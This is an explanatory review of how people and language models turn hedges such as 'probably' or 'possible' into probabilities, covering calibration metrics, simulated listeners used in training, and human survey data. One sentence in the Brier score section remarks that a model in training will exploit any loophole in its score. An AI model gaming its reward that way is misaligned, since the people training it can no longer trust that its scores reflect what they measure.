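# Do Simulated Listeners Read Expressions of Uncertainty as People Do?

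## What does it mean for confidence wording to be calibrated for a listener?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions in ordinary sentences that usually indicate how far to trust the answer. An epistemic marker is a word or phrase that signals how sure a speaker is, such as "certainly", "I think", "probably" or "unlikely". A hedge is an epistemic marker that expresses less than full certainty, such as "I think" but not "certainly". The speaker is the model or person who gives the answer and expresses a level of confidence in it. The listener, or reader, is whoever takes in the answer and forms a belief about whether it is right. A listener's reading of a marker is the probability that the listener takes it to express.

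How people interpret expressions of uncertainty matters because at least one major developer prefers words to numbers. In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells them to express uncertainty in conversational language and to avoid percentages unless a user or developer asks for them. For an answer with a decent chance of being wrong, the suggested phrases include "I think", "I believe" and "It might be". Unlike a percentage, these phrases leave readers to estimate the probability themselves.

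### Three quantities that can come apart

A hedged answer involves three separate quantities: how often the speaker is right, how sure the speaker is, and what the listener comes to believe. Researchers often measure how sure a language model is by the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that users see only the text, not those probabilities.

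Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured all three. In their example, a model gives its answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.46, a person who reads the model's explanation gives it 0.95, and the answer is wrong. In the experiments, participants read explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. When one right and one wrong answer were compared at random, the model's internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75 to 78% of the time. Participants' confidence was higher for the right one only about 59 to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence therefore contained usable information about their errors, but most of that information did not reach participants through the default explanations.

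Part of the problem there was that the model's wording did not match its internal confidence. When the researchers kept only the judgments in which the wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") did match, participants' estimates came closer to the truth. But wording can match a speaker's confidence perfectly and still mislead. Suppose a speaker is 60% sure of each of a hundred answers, is right about sixty of them, and says "probably" each time to mean 60%. A reader who takes "probably" to mean 80% will expect eighty right answers and get sixty. If this reader looks up only answers that seem less than 70% certain, they will look up none of the hundred.

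Listener calibration is how closely the probabilities that listeners form from answers match how often those answers are right. It is perfect if, of all the answers a listener gives a 70% chance of being right, 70% are right, and the same holds for every other probability. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines the calibration of a model's text this way, always with respect to a particular reader. So no phrase is well calibrated in itself, and a word like "probably" may mislead some audiences but not others.

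This definition does not depend on how sure the speaker is. A speaker could be 60% sure, be right 80% of the time, and say "probably" to a reader who takes that to mean 80%. The reader would be well informed, but only by accident. In practice, a speaker can vary its wording usefully only if it can tell its better answers from its worse ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found that confidence exceeds accuracy on average. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

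"The listener" is also a simplification, because readers differ. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the perceived confidence of an answer as a spread of probabilities, with one number for its centre and another for how closely readers agree. The centre alone can hide individual errors. If half of readers take "probably" as 0.6 and half as 0.8, and such answers are right 70% of the time, the average reading is correct but every reader is off by 0.1.

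### Scoring a listener's probabilities

Three measures recur in this field, and a small example shows how they differ. A speaker gives ten answers. It introduces five with "I'm fairly sure", and four of those are right. It introduces the other five with "It might be", and two of those are right. Ruth, Omar and Ines read the answers and know nothing about the subject, so they judge each answer by its wording alone.

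| Listener | "I'm fairly sure" (4 of 5 right) | "It might be" (2 of 5 right) | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.200 |
| Omar | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.225 |
| Ines | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To compute it, one sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, finds the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, usually weighting larger groups more. A lower ECE means better calibration. Ruth's probabilities equal the shares of right answers, so her ECE is 0. Omar is 0.1 too high on the first phrase and 0.2 too low on the second. Each phrase covers half the answers, so his ECE is 0.15.

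ECE ignores the direction of an error, so trusting one phrase too much and the other too little both raise Omar's ECE. It also depends on how the answers are grouped. If all ten of Omar's answers are in one group, his average confidence is 0.55 and the accuracy is 0.6, so the ECE is only 0.05. Published studies use different numbers of groups, and some weight the groups equally, so ECE figures from different studies are hard to compare.

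AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. (The percentages from Steyvers and colleagues above are AUROC values.) Six of the ten answers are right and four are wrong, which makes 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. For Ruth, the right answer has the higher probability in 12 pairs, the two are tied in 10, and the wrong answer is higher in 2. Counting each tie as half gives her an AUROC of 17/24, or 0.71.

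Omar's AUROC is the same as Ruth's. His probabilities are hers pulled further apart, which raises ECE from 0 to 0.15 but keeps the order, so all 24 comparisons come out as before. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that any rescaling that keeps the order leaves AUROC unchanged. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) points out that a model could even have a perfect AUROC while never reporting a confidence above one in a thousand. AUROC can therefore show that a listener trusts right answers more than wrong ones, but not that the listener trusts either of them the right amount.

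Ines has the opposite weakness. She has noticed that the speaker is right six times in ten, so she gives every answer a probability of 0.6. Her ECE is a perfect 0, but her probabilities are useless for deciding which answers to check because they are all the same. Band and colleagues warn about this case. The problem is visible in her AUROC, which is 0.5, no better than chance.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is again better. A right answer at a probability of 0.9 costs 0.01, and a wrong answer at 0.9 costs 0.81. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. The reason takes one line of algebra. If an answer is right with probability q and the listener gives it p, the expected cost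 is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the listener, and the squared gap is zero only when p equals q. In the table, Ruth's score is just the unavoidable part, 0.200. Omar's two misreadings add 0.025 to his score, and ignoring the wording adds 0.040 to Ines's. Omar therefore has a better Brier score than Ines, although Ines ties with Ruth on ECE. This makes a proper scoring rule a safer training target than ECE, because a model in training will exploit any loophole in the score.

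### Why a model does the listening

All of these measures need a number for each answer, so somebody has to turn a hedge like "It might be" into a probability before scoring it. Some training methods avoid this step by having the speaker state its confidence as a number. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), for example, uses a reward that combines correctness with a Brier score on the model's own confidence estimate.

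People could do this, but they would have to be paid. Steyvers and colleagues paid 301 participants $5 or $8 each to judge 40 answers apiece, or roughly 12,000 judgments for $2,100. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), which trains a speaker on whether a listener accepts or rejects its answers, drew ten answers to each of 10,000 questions. At the same rate, human judgments on those 100,000 answers would cost about $17,500 and take about 1,450 hours of paid reading. A large laboratory could afford that once, but a speaker changes as it trains. Judgments of last week's answers are little help in assessing this week's, and many training runs need new judgments at every step.

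Hence the simulated listener: a language model that stands in for a human listener in training or evaluation. The substitution is part of a wider habit. *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment with human and simulated users, cites a growing body of work in which models replace costly human participants. In the training of speakers, the simulated listener sits inside a loop:

1. The speaker receives a question with a known answer and writes a reply, including whatever hedges or assurances it chooses.
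2. The simulated listener reads the reply and returns a probability that it is right. Its instructions tell it to set aside its own knowledge of the subject, so that it judges what the reply conveys.
3. A program checks the reply against the known answer and scores the listener's probability. A high probability for a right answer scores well, and a high probability for a wrong one scores badly.
4. An update to the speaker's weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output, makes high-scoring replies more likely in future.

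Two kinds of training can carry out the update. Preference fine-tuning uses pairs of replies to the same question, with one reply in each pair marked as better. It adjusts the model's weights to make the better reply more likely relative to the worse one.

Reinforcement learning gives each of the model's replies a numerical reward and adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward replies more likely. The updated model then writes new replies, and the process repeats many times.

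Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used preference fine-tuning. Band and colleagues used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model based on the probability a simulated reader assigned to the true answer. They trained a small model to act as the reader because a full-sized language model would have used more compute than they wanted during training.

This loop uses no human responses. The score in step 3 is proper for the simulated listener in step 2, so it rewards wording that brings that model's probabilities close to the truth, however people would read the same wording. Suppose people and the simulated listener put all replies in the same order of confidence but assign them different numbers, as Ruth and Omar do. Any gain in AUROC would then carry over to people in full, while a gain in ECE might shrink or vanish. If people and the simulated listener order the replies differently, even the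 gain in AUROC is in doubt. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues treat a higher AUROC as better calibration, a looser usage that hides the difference between getting the order right and getting the numbers right.

A speaker that has learned to give a simulated listener accurate beliefs about its answers may not do the same for people who read them. Transfer is the extent to which a gain measured with a simulated listener also appears with people. Whether there is enough transfer has to be tested, and it depends first on how people and models read the same phrases.

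## What probabilities do people attach to hedges, and does it matter that a machine is speaking?

Evidence about the probabilities people attach to hedges goes back to intelligence work. In March 1951 American officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year should be considered a "serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent (1964) recalls that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the planning staff had taken it to mean much lower odds. He then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

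In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts to mark the chances out of 100, in steps of ten, that each of 41 expressions conveyed. Sixty-three policy officers answered a shorter version. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of respondents came within ten points of the most common answer, and 16 of the 41 expressions met that standard. The table compares some of the analysts' answers with averages from *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which pooled psychological studies to assign values to 115 epistemic markers.

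| Phrase | Analysts' most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of it | Pooled average |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost certain(ly) | 90% | 99% | 92% |
| probable, probably | 75% | 90% | 68% |
| likely | 70% | 83% | 66% |
| believe | 70% | 55% | 67% |
| may | 50% | 73% | 50% |
| possibly | 50% | 53% | 38% |
| unlikely | 20% | 80% | 20% |

The typical values are close for every word except "possibly", although one column comes from Cold War analysts and the other mostly from students. But barely half of the analysts put "believe" within ten points of 70%, and only two-thirds put "might" within ten points of 50%, so both words failed Wark's test of agreement. "I believe" and "It might be" are two of the phrases OpenAI suggests for doubtful answers.

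### Averages agree, readers scatter

Averages for common phrases have barely changed in half a century. Lichtenstein and Newman (1967), in *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, asked 188 people to assign a probability to each of 41 phrases. The average for "likely" was 72%, according to Duan and colleagues. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, asked a similar question of 809 members of the public, most of them in English-speaking countries, and the average for "likely" was 75%.

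Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, tabulated average values for 52 expressions from 20 studies of students, physicians, science writers and others. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly between studies. They also found that "very" halves the distance between a phrase and the end of the scale. If "likely" means 66%, which is 34 points short of certainty, "very likely" should be 17 points short, at 83%. Duan and colleagues' pooled value is 85%. For "very unlikely", the rule gives 10% and the pooled value is 12%.

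*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) combines 21 studies published between 1967 and 2018. The averages for 35 expressions rise fairly evenly from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite". But for 29 of the 35, the studies differed from one another by more than chance would explain. Mosteller and Youtz's verdict can still stand, because a test for such differences detects whether they exist but shows little about how large they are. The average for "impossible" is probably as high as 7% because nobody can answer below zero, so every careless or eccentric answer pulls it up.

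Pooled values also depend on who pooled them. Vogel and colleagues put "reasonably possible" at 62%, while Duan and colleagues, who used that meta-analysis as one of their sources, put it at 50%. Duan and colleagues also list "impossible" at 0%. A researcher who compares a language model with "the human value" of a phrase is therefore choosing one set of pooled values, and for some phrases another set would differ by about ten percentage points.

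People agree more on the order of hedges than on the probabilities they attach to them. Vogel and colleagues describe a study of 23 expressions in which the ranking was fairly stable across British, Greek and Malaysian samples, but the probabilities differed considerably. Dhami and Wallsten (2005), in *Interpersonal Comparison of Subjective Probabilities*, found something similar between individuals. People had few phrases for uncertainty in common, but phrases with the same rank in two people's vocabularies had similar meanings. Smaller surveys also fit the pattern, including one of 123 people by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider (2019) that language model researchers often cite.

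Individual readers, however, differ widely in the probability they attach to the same word. Vogel and colleagues cite an experiment in which readings of "likely" ran from 50% to 95%. Collins, in *Words of estimative probability*, reports a survey of 1,700 people in which the middle 90% of answers for "likely" ran from 55% to 90%. For phrases in sentences from intelligence reports, Wintle and colleagues found a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance of an answer from the average) of 13 points for "likely" and 21 points for "unlikely".

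This scatter has a price, and the Brier score makes it easy to work out. Suppose that answers marked with some phrase are right a fraction q of the time, and that listeners simply adopt their own readings p of the phrase as their beliefs. If those readings have mean m and standard deviation s, the avoidable part of the score, averaged over listeners, is

average of (p − q)² = (m − q)² + s².

A speaker can shrink the first term by choosing a phrase whose average reading fits its accuracy. The second term stays as long as the speaker uses the same phrase with the same audience. With the figures from Wintle and colleagues, s² is 0.017 for "likely" and 0.043 for "unlikely". So even if the average reading of "unlikely" matched its accuracy exactly, a general audience would lose about as much as Ines did in the earlier example by ignoring the wording (0.040). The true figure may well be higher,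 because many of the participants could consult an official scale while they answered.

Some of the scatter arises because a single reader often attaches a range of probabilities to a phrase. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) describes experiments that Wallsten and colleagues ran in 1986 with spinners, wheels of chance divided into coloured sectors. Participants saw two spinners at a time and judged which one a phrase described better, and by how much. From these judgments the researchers drew a curve for each person, showing how well every probability from 0 to 1 fitted the phrase. Most curves were broad, and they differed in shape as well as position. In a later experiment of the same type, about two-thirds of the curves for "unlikely" peaked somewhere above zero, while a quarter fell as the probability rose from zero, meaning that the word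 best fitted events with almost no chance of happening.

A single number for a phrase is therefore a summary that people give because the question requires one. Adam Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, found evidence of this in an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people gave percentages for 19 phrases and chose the stronger phrase in a series of pairs. Some contradicted their first choice when the same pair came up again in reverse order. Participants split almost evenly over whether "could happen" or "might happen" was stronger. More than half of the percentages were multiples of ten, and one participant in five rounded every answer, so gaps of two or three points between groups, or between people and a model, mean little. Participants' backgrounds mattered less than one might expect. Other things being equal, Americans' estimates were about 1.03 times those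 of Britons. But people who take such a quiz for fun are hardly a random sample, and differences between them may understate differences in the population.

### The two meanings of "possible"

Mosteller and Youtz named "possible" as an exception to the pattern of agreed averages because it had distinctly different meanings for different people. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), which uses their synthesis as its human benchmark, describes two clusters of readings, one near 0% and the other near 50%. The benchmark average for "possible" is about 37%, but few people seem to have that value in mind.

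Kent had already described two uses of "possible". In one, it means only that something is neither certain nor ruled out, and the speaker declines to give odds. In the other, it ranks below "certain" and "probable" and means a chance under 40, 30 or 20%. Readers who have the second use in mind already have a low number to give, while those who have the first in mind don't, and may well choose the middle of the scale if they must give one.

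When respondents marked several adjacent figures, Wark recorded the mean, so he would have entered Kent's own range of 10 to 90% for "possible" as 50. Some of the fifties in the table may therefore stand for "no idea" and others for even odds. In the spinner experiments, too, "possible" covered a wide range. Asked for the lowest and highest probability that a phrase could express, the typical participant gave a range of more than 50 points for "possible", compared with about 10 for "almost certain".

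In an invented but plausible example, 29% of readers take "possible" to mean 5% and the other 71% take it to mean 50%, for an average of 37%. If a model uses the word before answers that are right 37% of the time, its readers' average estimate is correct. But the first group dismisses answers that are right more than a third of the time, and the second gives them even odds. The scatter term is 0.042. Changing how often the model says "possible", or the accuracy of the answers that follow, could not make both groups' estimates correct at once. A simulated listener that returns one probability cannot represent both groups either.

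Adding an adjective to "possibility" does not make its meaning much clearer. Members of Kent's board disagreed about what "serious possibility" meant in 1951. In Wark's survey, analysts' answers for the same phrase had two peaks, and only 49% were within ten percentage points of the 60% that Wark lists as the typical answer. Answers for "real possibility" ranged from 20 to 80% in the survey that Collins reports, and those for "realistic possibility" had the highest variance of any phrase in Kucharski's quiz. A speaker that wants to be understood should probably avoid all such phrases.

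### What shifts a reading

Readers also attach different probabilities to the same phrase depending on what it describes. The best-documented influence is the base rate, or how common the event already seems. Wallsten and Budescu report a test of weather forecasters, for whom "chance" has a fixed official meaning in rain forecasts. In medical examples, the forecasters took the word to mean 39% when it described a sprain after twisting an ankle at football, which is common, and 18% when it described life-threatening effects from a flu vaccination, which are rare. Other participants gave "probable" a higher number for snow in the North Carolina mountains in December than in October. If professionals with an official definition do this, chatbot users surely will. People also gave phrases for low and middling probabilities different numbers depending on whether there were two possible outcomes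 or four. A hedge on a yes-or-no question may therefore read differently from the same hedge on a question with four options.

The effect of severity is harder to establish. Weber and Hilton (1990) found that people reading medical scenarios gave the same phrase a higher probability when the outcome was worse. They pointed out that serious illnesses also tend to be rarer than mild ones, which makes the effects of severity and rarity difficult to separate. In a different study, cancer patients responded similarly to phrases about mild and fatal side effects of a transfusion. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) explain the severity effect by politeness. People often hedge out of tact when they have little doubt, as in "you might be misinformed". A patient who hears "it is possible that you will lose your hearing" may therefore suspect the doctor of tact and raise the estimate. This explanation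 depends on what listeners think the speaker is trying to do, so it would apply to a chatbot only if listeners suspect it of tact too.

The evidence on negative wording is more mixed than the older studies suggest. If "likely" and "unlikely" were symmetrical, their values would add up to 100%. In Lichtenstein and Newman's data, "quite likely" was 79% and "quite unlikely" 11%, a total of 90. In Petridis and colleagues' human benchmark, the total is 85 for "likely" and "unlikely", and 84 for "probable" and "improbable". Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989), in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, likewise found that negative phrases mostly lie further from 50% than their positive partners. But in Wintle and colleagues' larger sample, the total for "likely" and "unlikely" was 97 for the bare phrases, which is nearly symmetrical, and 102 in sentences, which slightly reverses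 the asymmetry. Readers still disagreed much more about "unlikely" than about "likely". Wintle and colleagues suggest that people get less practice in judging unlikely events, since they notice events that happen more than events that don't.

The setting can change how people interpret a phrase more than any of these influences. Wintle and colleagues found averages of 73% for "likely" and 29% for "unlikely" in sentences from intelligence reports. They compare these with averages of 54% and 44% in an earlier study by Budescu and colleagues, which used sentences from climate reports. Readers of the climate sentences barely distinguished the two words. Different layouts of the official scales may explain part of the gap, and so may readers' views on the climate, which Budescu and colleagues found were related to how they interpreted the words. Wallsten and Budescu also cite two studies in which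 people disagreed more about the meaning of most phrases in a specific context than without one. Most word lists leave out context, so they probably make the phrases seem clearer than they are in use. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, controlled for context by asking their 94 baseline participants about statements nobody could check, such as the number of pets a stranger's boss has.

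The last distinction is between stating a likelihood and stating one's confidence. "It is almost certain that the bridge opened in 1932" presents the matter as settled by the evidence, while "I am almost certain that it opened in 1932" describes a state of mind, which a listener who doubts the speaker can discount. The pooled list that Duan and colleagues compiled has no matched pair of this kind, but Wark's survey comes close. Analysts gave "good chance" a typical value of 70%, and gave the same value, with similar agreement, to a sentence beginning "We believe the chances are good that". However, they wrote and read such sentences for a living and may have treated "we believe" as house style.

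Duan and colleagues' list does contain many first-person phrases, and these are the closest match to how chatbots talk. Most appear to come from a single study by Wesson and Pulford (2009), with 96 ratings per phrase. The original ratings ran from 1 to 7, and Duan and colleagues stretched them onto a scale from 0 to 1. The results are therefore not probabilities that anyone gave, and comparing them with the values for "likely" or "probable" is risky. Comparisons within the set are safer:

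| Phrase | Converted rating |
|---|---|
| "I know it's" | 0.90 |
| "I could be mistaken but I'm sure it's" | 0.64 |
| "I think it's" | 0.63 |
| "I'm not sure, but it may be" | 0.53 |
| "It's …, I think" | 0.52 |
| "Not sure" | 0.42 |

Moving "I think" from before the answer to after it lowers the rating by 11 points, which no list of single words would predict. "I'm not sure, but it may be" rates 11 points higher than "not sure" alone, perhaps because a speaker who still offers an answer seems to have some reason for it.

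### When a chatbot is the speaker

Participants in the word-to-number studies above judged a phrase on its own, a sentence from an official report, or a remark by a named person, but never a statement by a chatbot. People would probably rank the phrases in the same order if a chatbot used them, since the order has held across countries and decades. The probabilities they attach to each phrase are more likely to change.

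A chatbot's reputation can act as a base rate when users interpret its hedges. A user who thinks it is right nine times in ten may hear "probably" as a warning, while another who thinks it is right half the time may hear an endorsement. Chatbot users are also always the recipients of these hedges. Wallsten and Budescu describe two experiments in which people who received a verbal forecast assigned it a value nearer 50% than the forecaster had intended. So even among people, what a speaker means by a hedge is a poor guide to what the listener understands. Recipients seem to sense this. In a survey of 442 students, 65% preferred to express their own uncertainty in words, but 70% preferred to receive other people's in numbers. OpenAI's default of words over percentages therefore matches how most of these students preferred to express uncertainty, but not how most preferred to receive it.

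People who read a chatbot's answer also respond to more than its hedges. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants overestimated how often the models were right. Petridis and colleagues highlight another result from those experiments, that longer explanations raised participants' confidence regardless of the models' actual accuracy. Length thus worked as an unintended epistemic marker. Human readers may interpret "probably" differently after five paragraphs than after one sentence, whereas a word list assigns it the same value in both cases. Explicit wording did affect participants' confidence in the same experiments when it matched the models' internal confidence. To lower a reader's confidence, a chatbot may therefore need to shorten its explanation as well as add a hedge, although the cut may remove reasons that the reader could have used to check the answer.

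Duan and colleagues tested, without human readers, how well chatbot hedges would distinguish right answers from wrong ones if a user took every hedge at its word-list value. They prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to include uncertainty phrases from their list in answers to questions in mathematics, medicine and science. They then converted each phrase to its pooled human value, averaging the values when an answer contained several. In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, the resulting scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. The exception was GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems, where the AUROC fell below 0.5, so a reader who trusted the hedges would have done worse than one who ignored them. AUROC measures only ranking, so these results don't show whether "likely" from GPT-4o is right 66% of the time, or whether a real user would read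 it as 66%.

A person's reading of a hedged answer is the probability they attach to it, and their reliance is what they do with it, such as copying it into an essay or looking it up first. The same reading can lead to different actions, depending on what is at stake. Someone who reads "I think" as 63% may accept a film recommendation but check a drug dose. A small change in the reading can also change the action when a larger one would not. A user who checks every answer below 70% will check at 68% but not at 72% or 95%.

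People can rely differently on two phrases even when they read them as the same probability. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers described a medical treatment's chance of working as either "some possibility" or "quite uncertain". A control group gave the two phrases the same probability, but almost three times as many participants endorsed the treatment when they read "some possibility", presumably because that phrase draws attention to success and the other to failure.

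That result should guide how we interpret studies of chatbot hedges that measure only behaviour. Kim and colleagues (2024) examined users' reliance on a language model and their trust in it. According to Duan and colleagues' summary, the specific phrasing of an uncertainty expression changed both, which may be the most important result for a chatbot designer. But even if a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure" and an impersonal one such as "it's not clear" lead to different amounts of reliance, people could still attach the same probability to both, as they did with the two descriptions of the treatment. To find out, a researcher would have to ask users for a probability as well as observe their behaviour. A simulated listener that returns a probability simulates only how people interpret a hedge, so it should be compared with the probabilities people give when asked.

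## Do language models attach the same probabilities to hedges as people do?

Language models rank hedges in nearly the same order as people do, from "almost no chance" up to "almost certain". Studies disagree about whether they also attach the same probabilities. Depending on the study, models put "likely" 15 percentage points higher than people do, about 5 points higher, or slightly lower. Much of that disagreement probably comes from how the researchers asked the question and which people they compared the models with, but some real differences remain.

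In an early comparison, Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 and 50 people to assign probabilities to 23 phrases (*A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases*). Half of the people imagined that they were doctors describing a drug's side effects, and half that they were consultants describing an investment. GPT-4's probabilities were closer to the participants' than a typical participant's were.

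That test is easier to pass than it sounds. Suppose that people's readings of a phrase have standard deviation s, and that a model's reading lies a distance b from their average. The average squared differences are then

between two people: 2s²

between the model and a person: s² + b².

The model agrees with people better than they agree with one another whenever b is smaller than s. For "likely", Wintle and colleagues found a standard deviation of 13 points, so a model could be 12 points from the average reader and still meet this condition. Maloney and colleagues measured distance over all 23 phrases at once, but the logic is much the same. GPT-4's answers were systematically more extreme than people's. Where it answered 90%, the line fitted to the human medians gives 77% for investments and 86% for side effects.

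### Phrases in sentences

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, stress the differences between models and people. They took 17 phrases from Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey and compared the answers of its 123 respondents with those of five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two small Llama 2 models and ERNIE-4.0, which Baidu trained mainly on Chinese text. All five are now several generations old. The researchers put each phrase into short sentences, such as "They will probably launch before us", and asked each model for the probability that they would launch first. The main comparison used 15 sentences per phrase. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero.

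In the 2024 preprint, GPT-3.5's answers differed from people's by more than chance would explain on 11 of the 17 phrases, and GPT-4's on 12. *npj Complexity* has since published the paper, and *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, Ballon's account of that version for the university, puts the number at 13 of 17. In the preprint, GPT-4's median differed from people's by 15 points for "likely" and by 10 points for "probable", "unlikely", "little chance" and "we doubt". The medians were the same for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". GPT-3.5 was usually closer to people than GPT-4 was, while the Llama models were often further away.

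*We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) illustrates the gap with a model that uses "likely" to mean 80% while a human reader assumes about 65%. But the experiment tested the models as listeners, so it shows how GPT-4 interpreted "likely" in a sentence, not how sure GPT-4 is when it writes the word.

Tang and colleagues studied GPT-4's choice of words in a separate experiment. They showed it 20 measurements, such as heights, and asked it to complete a sentence about the next one with a phrase from a list that ran from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not". GPT-4 performed better than chance but far from perfectly. When the true probability rose or fell steadily over a series of questions, GPT-4's phrases rarely moved in the wrong direction, but only because it kept choosing the same phrase.

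The sentences may account for part of the gap on "likely". The model was prompted for its own estimate of the event's probability, and many of the sentences describe things that are usually true anyway, such as a museum getting crowded on weekends or a mountain trail offering fine views at dawn. A listener who combines the hedge with general knowledge should give such sentences a higher probability than the hedge alone would justify. None of the 123 survey respondents saw these sentences, so it is unknown whether people would have raised their estimates too.

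The results for Chinese have a similar weakness. Translating the 15 sentences moved both GPT models' medians by 10 points for "highly likely". For "we doubt", it moved GPT-3.5's median by 65 points and GPT-4's by 40. That was also the only phrase on which ERNIE-4.0 was 40 points away from the human median. Shifts that large look like a translation problem. The usual Chinese verb for "doubt", *huáiyí*, can also mean "suspect", which turns "we doubt that it will rain" into a prediction of rain. The study compared ERNIE-4.0 with human answers from the same survey about English phrases, so it can't show whether the model reads Chinese hedges as Chinese speakers do.

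Sentences about "he" or "she" produced less varied answers than the neutral ones. For "highly likely", "improbable" and "highly unlikely", the GPT models sometimes gave the same number for every sentence. Kejriwal writes that estimates often became more rigid when a prompt changed from "he" to "she", but the preprint reports no significant difference between the two pronouns for nearly all phrases. It also doesn't establish that gender affects the answers at all, because the ten gendered sentences all describe habits, such as taking the bus to work or reading before bed, whereas the neutral ones mix habits with single events and matters of fact. The answers may have been more uniform because the sentences were more alike. A version with "they take the bus to work" would have separated the effect of gender from the effect of sentence type.

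### Phrases on their own

Petridis and colleagues presented 11 phrases, from "impossible" to "certain", on their own, not in sentences, to 19 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and small open models such as Mistral-7B. They asked for the probability, from 0 to 100, that the event described by the word would happen. Each model answered ten times per phrase, and the researchers compared the averages with those of Mosteller and Youtz.

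The models' average probabilities put the phrases in the same order as people's did. For "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", the models gave almost exactly the same values as people and hardly differed from one another. They rated most other phrases higher than people did. For example, the models' averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96, compared with 85 for people, so the models rated the two words about 5 points higher on average.

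| Pair | Models' total | Human total | Average shift per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| impossible, certain | 99.9 | 98 | +1.0 |
| very unlikely, very likely | 95.7 | 93 | +1.4 |
| improbable, probable | 91.3 | 84 | +3.6 |
| unlikely, likely | 95.7 | 85 | +5.4 |

The evidence that negative words such as "unlikely" shift more than positive words is weak, although the abstract singles them out for an upward bias. Across the 19 models, the difference had a mean of 2.1 points and a median of 0.9. It was right at the usual threshold for significance in one statistical test and just outside it in another. It was not significant when the models also had to explain their answers.

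Even the general upward shift depends on the benchmark. The models show no upward shift on this pair when compared with Wintle and colleagues' readers, whose total for the bare words was 97. Petridis and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark is old and that people's readings may have changed since. Wintle and colleagues' averages might also be unusual, so the safest conclusion is that the shift for ordinary words is about as large as the disagreement between human studies.

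"Possible" had the largest gap between models and people, at about 51 for the models and 37 for people, and the models also disagreed most about it. But human readings of "possible" fall into two clusters, so an answer of 51 matches the readers near 50% and is far from those near 0%. The prompt may have encouraged this answer by describing 50 as equally likely to happen or not, which is a natural choice for a word that doesn't indicate how likely something is. Kejriwal suggests that models may be averaging over conflicting uses of a word in their training data, but then we would expect an answer nearer 37.

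A second version of the prompt asked for three or four sentences of reasoning along with the number. Most models' answers then varied less between runs, but the upward shift remained and the differences between models grew. The answers of two small models, Qwen-14B and Llama 3 8B, seem to have moved further from people's on "possible" and "probable". For 13 of the 19 models, the gap between negative and positive words shrank.

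Explanations also introduced errors. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model in its family, usually put "impossible" near zero, but sometimes at 50% for lack of context, and once at 90% after reversing the scale. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes ignored "certain" and "almost certain" and estimated how likely anyone was to type the prompt. Several larger models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, gave consistent answers for nearly every word but varied much more on "possible" when they had to explain their answers. This may be because their explanations brought out both of its meanings, although Petridis and colleagues had too few answers to test for two clusters. These errors are worth checking for when a simulated listener reasons before it answers, since a single reading of "impossible" as 90% could distort a speaker's reward.

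### From number to word and back

A model might interpret "likely" as 75% but use the word to express 90%. To measure this mismatch, Petridis and colleagues drew random numbers from 0 to 100 and asked each model for a word or short phrase that described each number as a probability. In a separate query, they asked the same model what probability that phrase represented. The error is the distance between the original number and the model's answer to the second query. Each model completed 150 trials, five for each of 30 draws.

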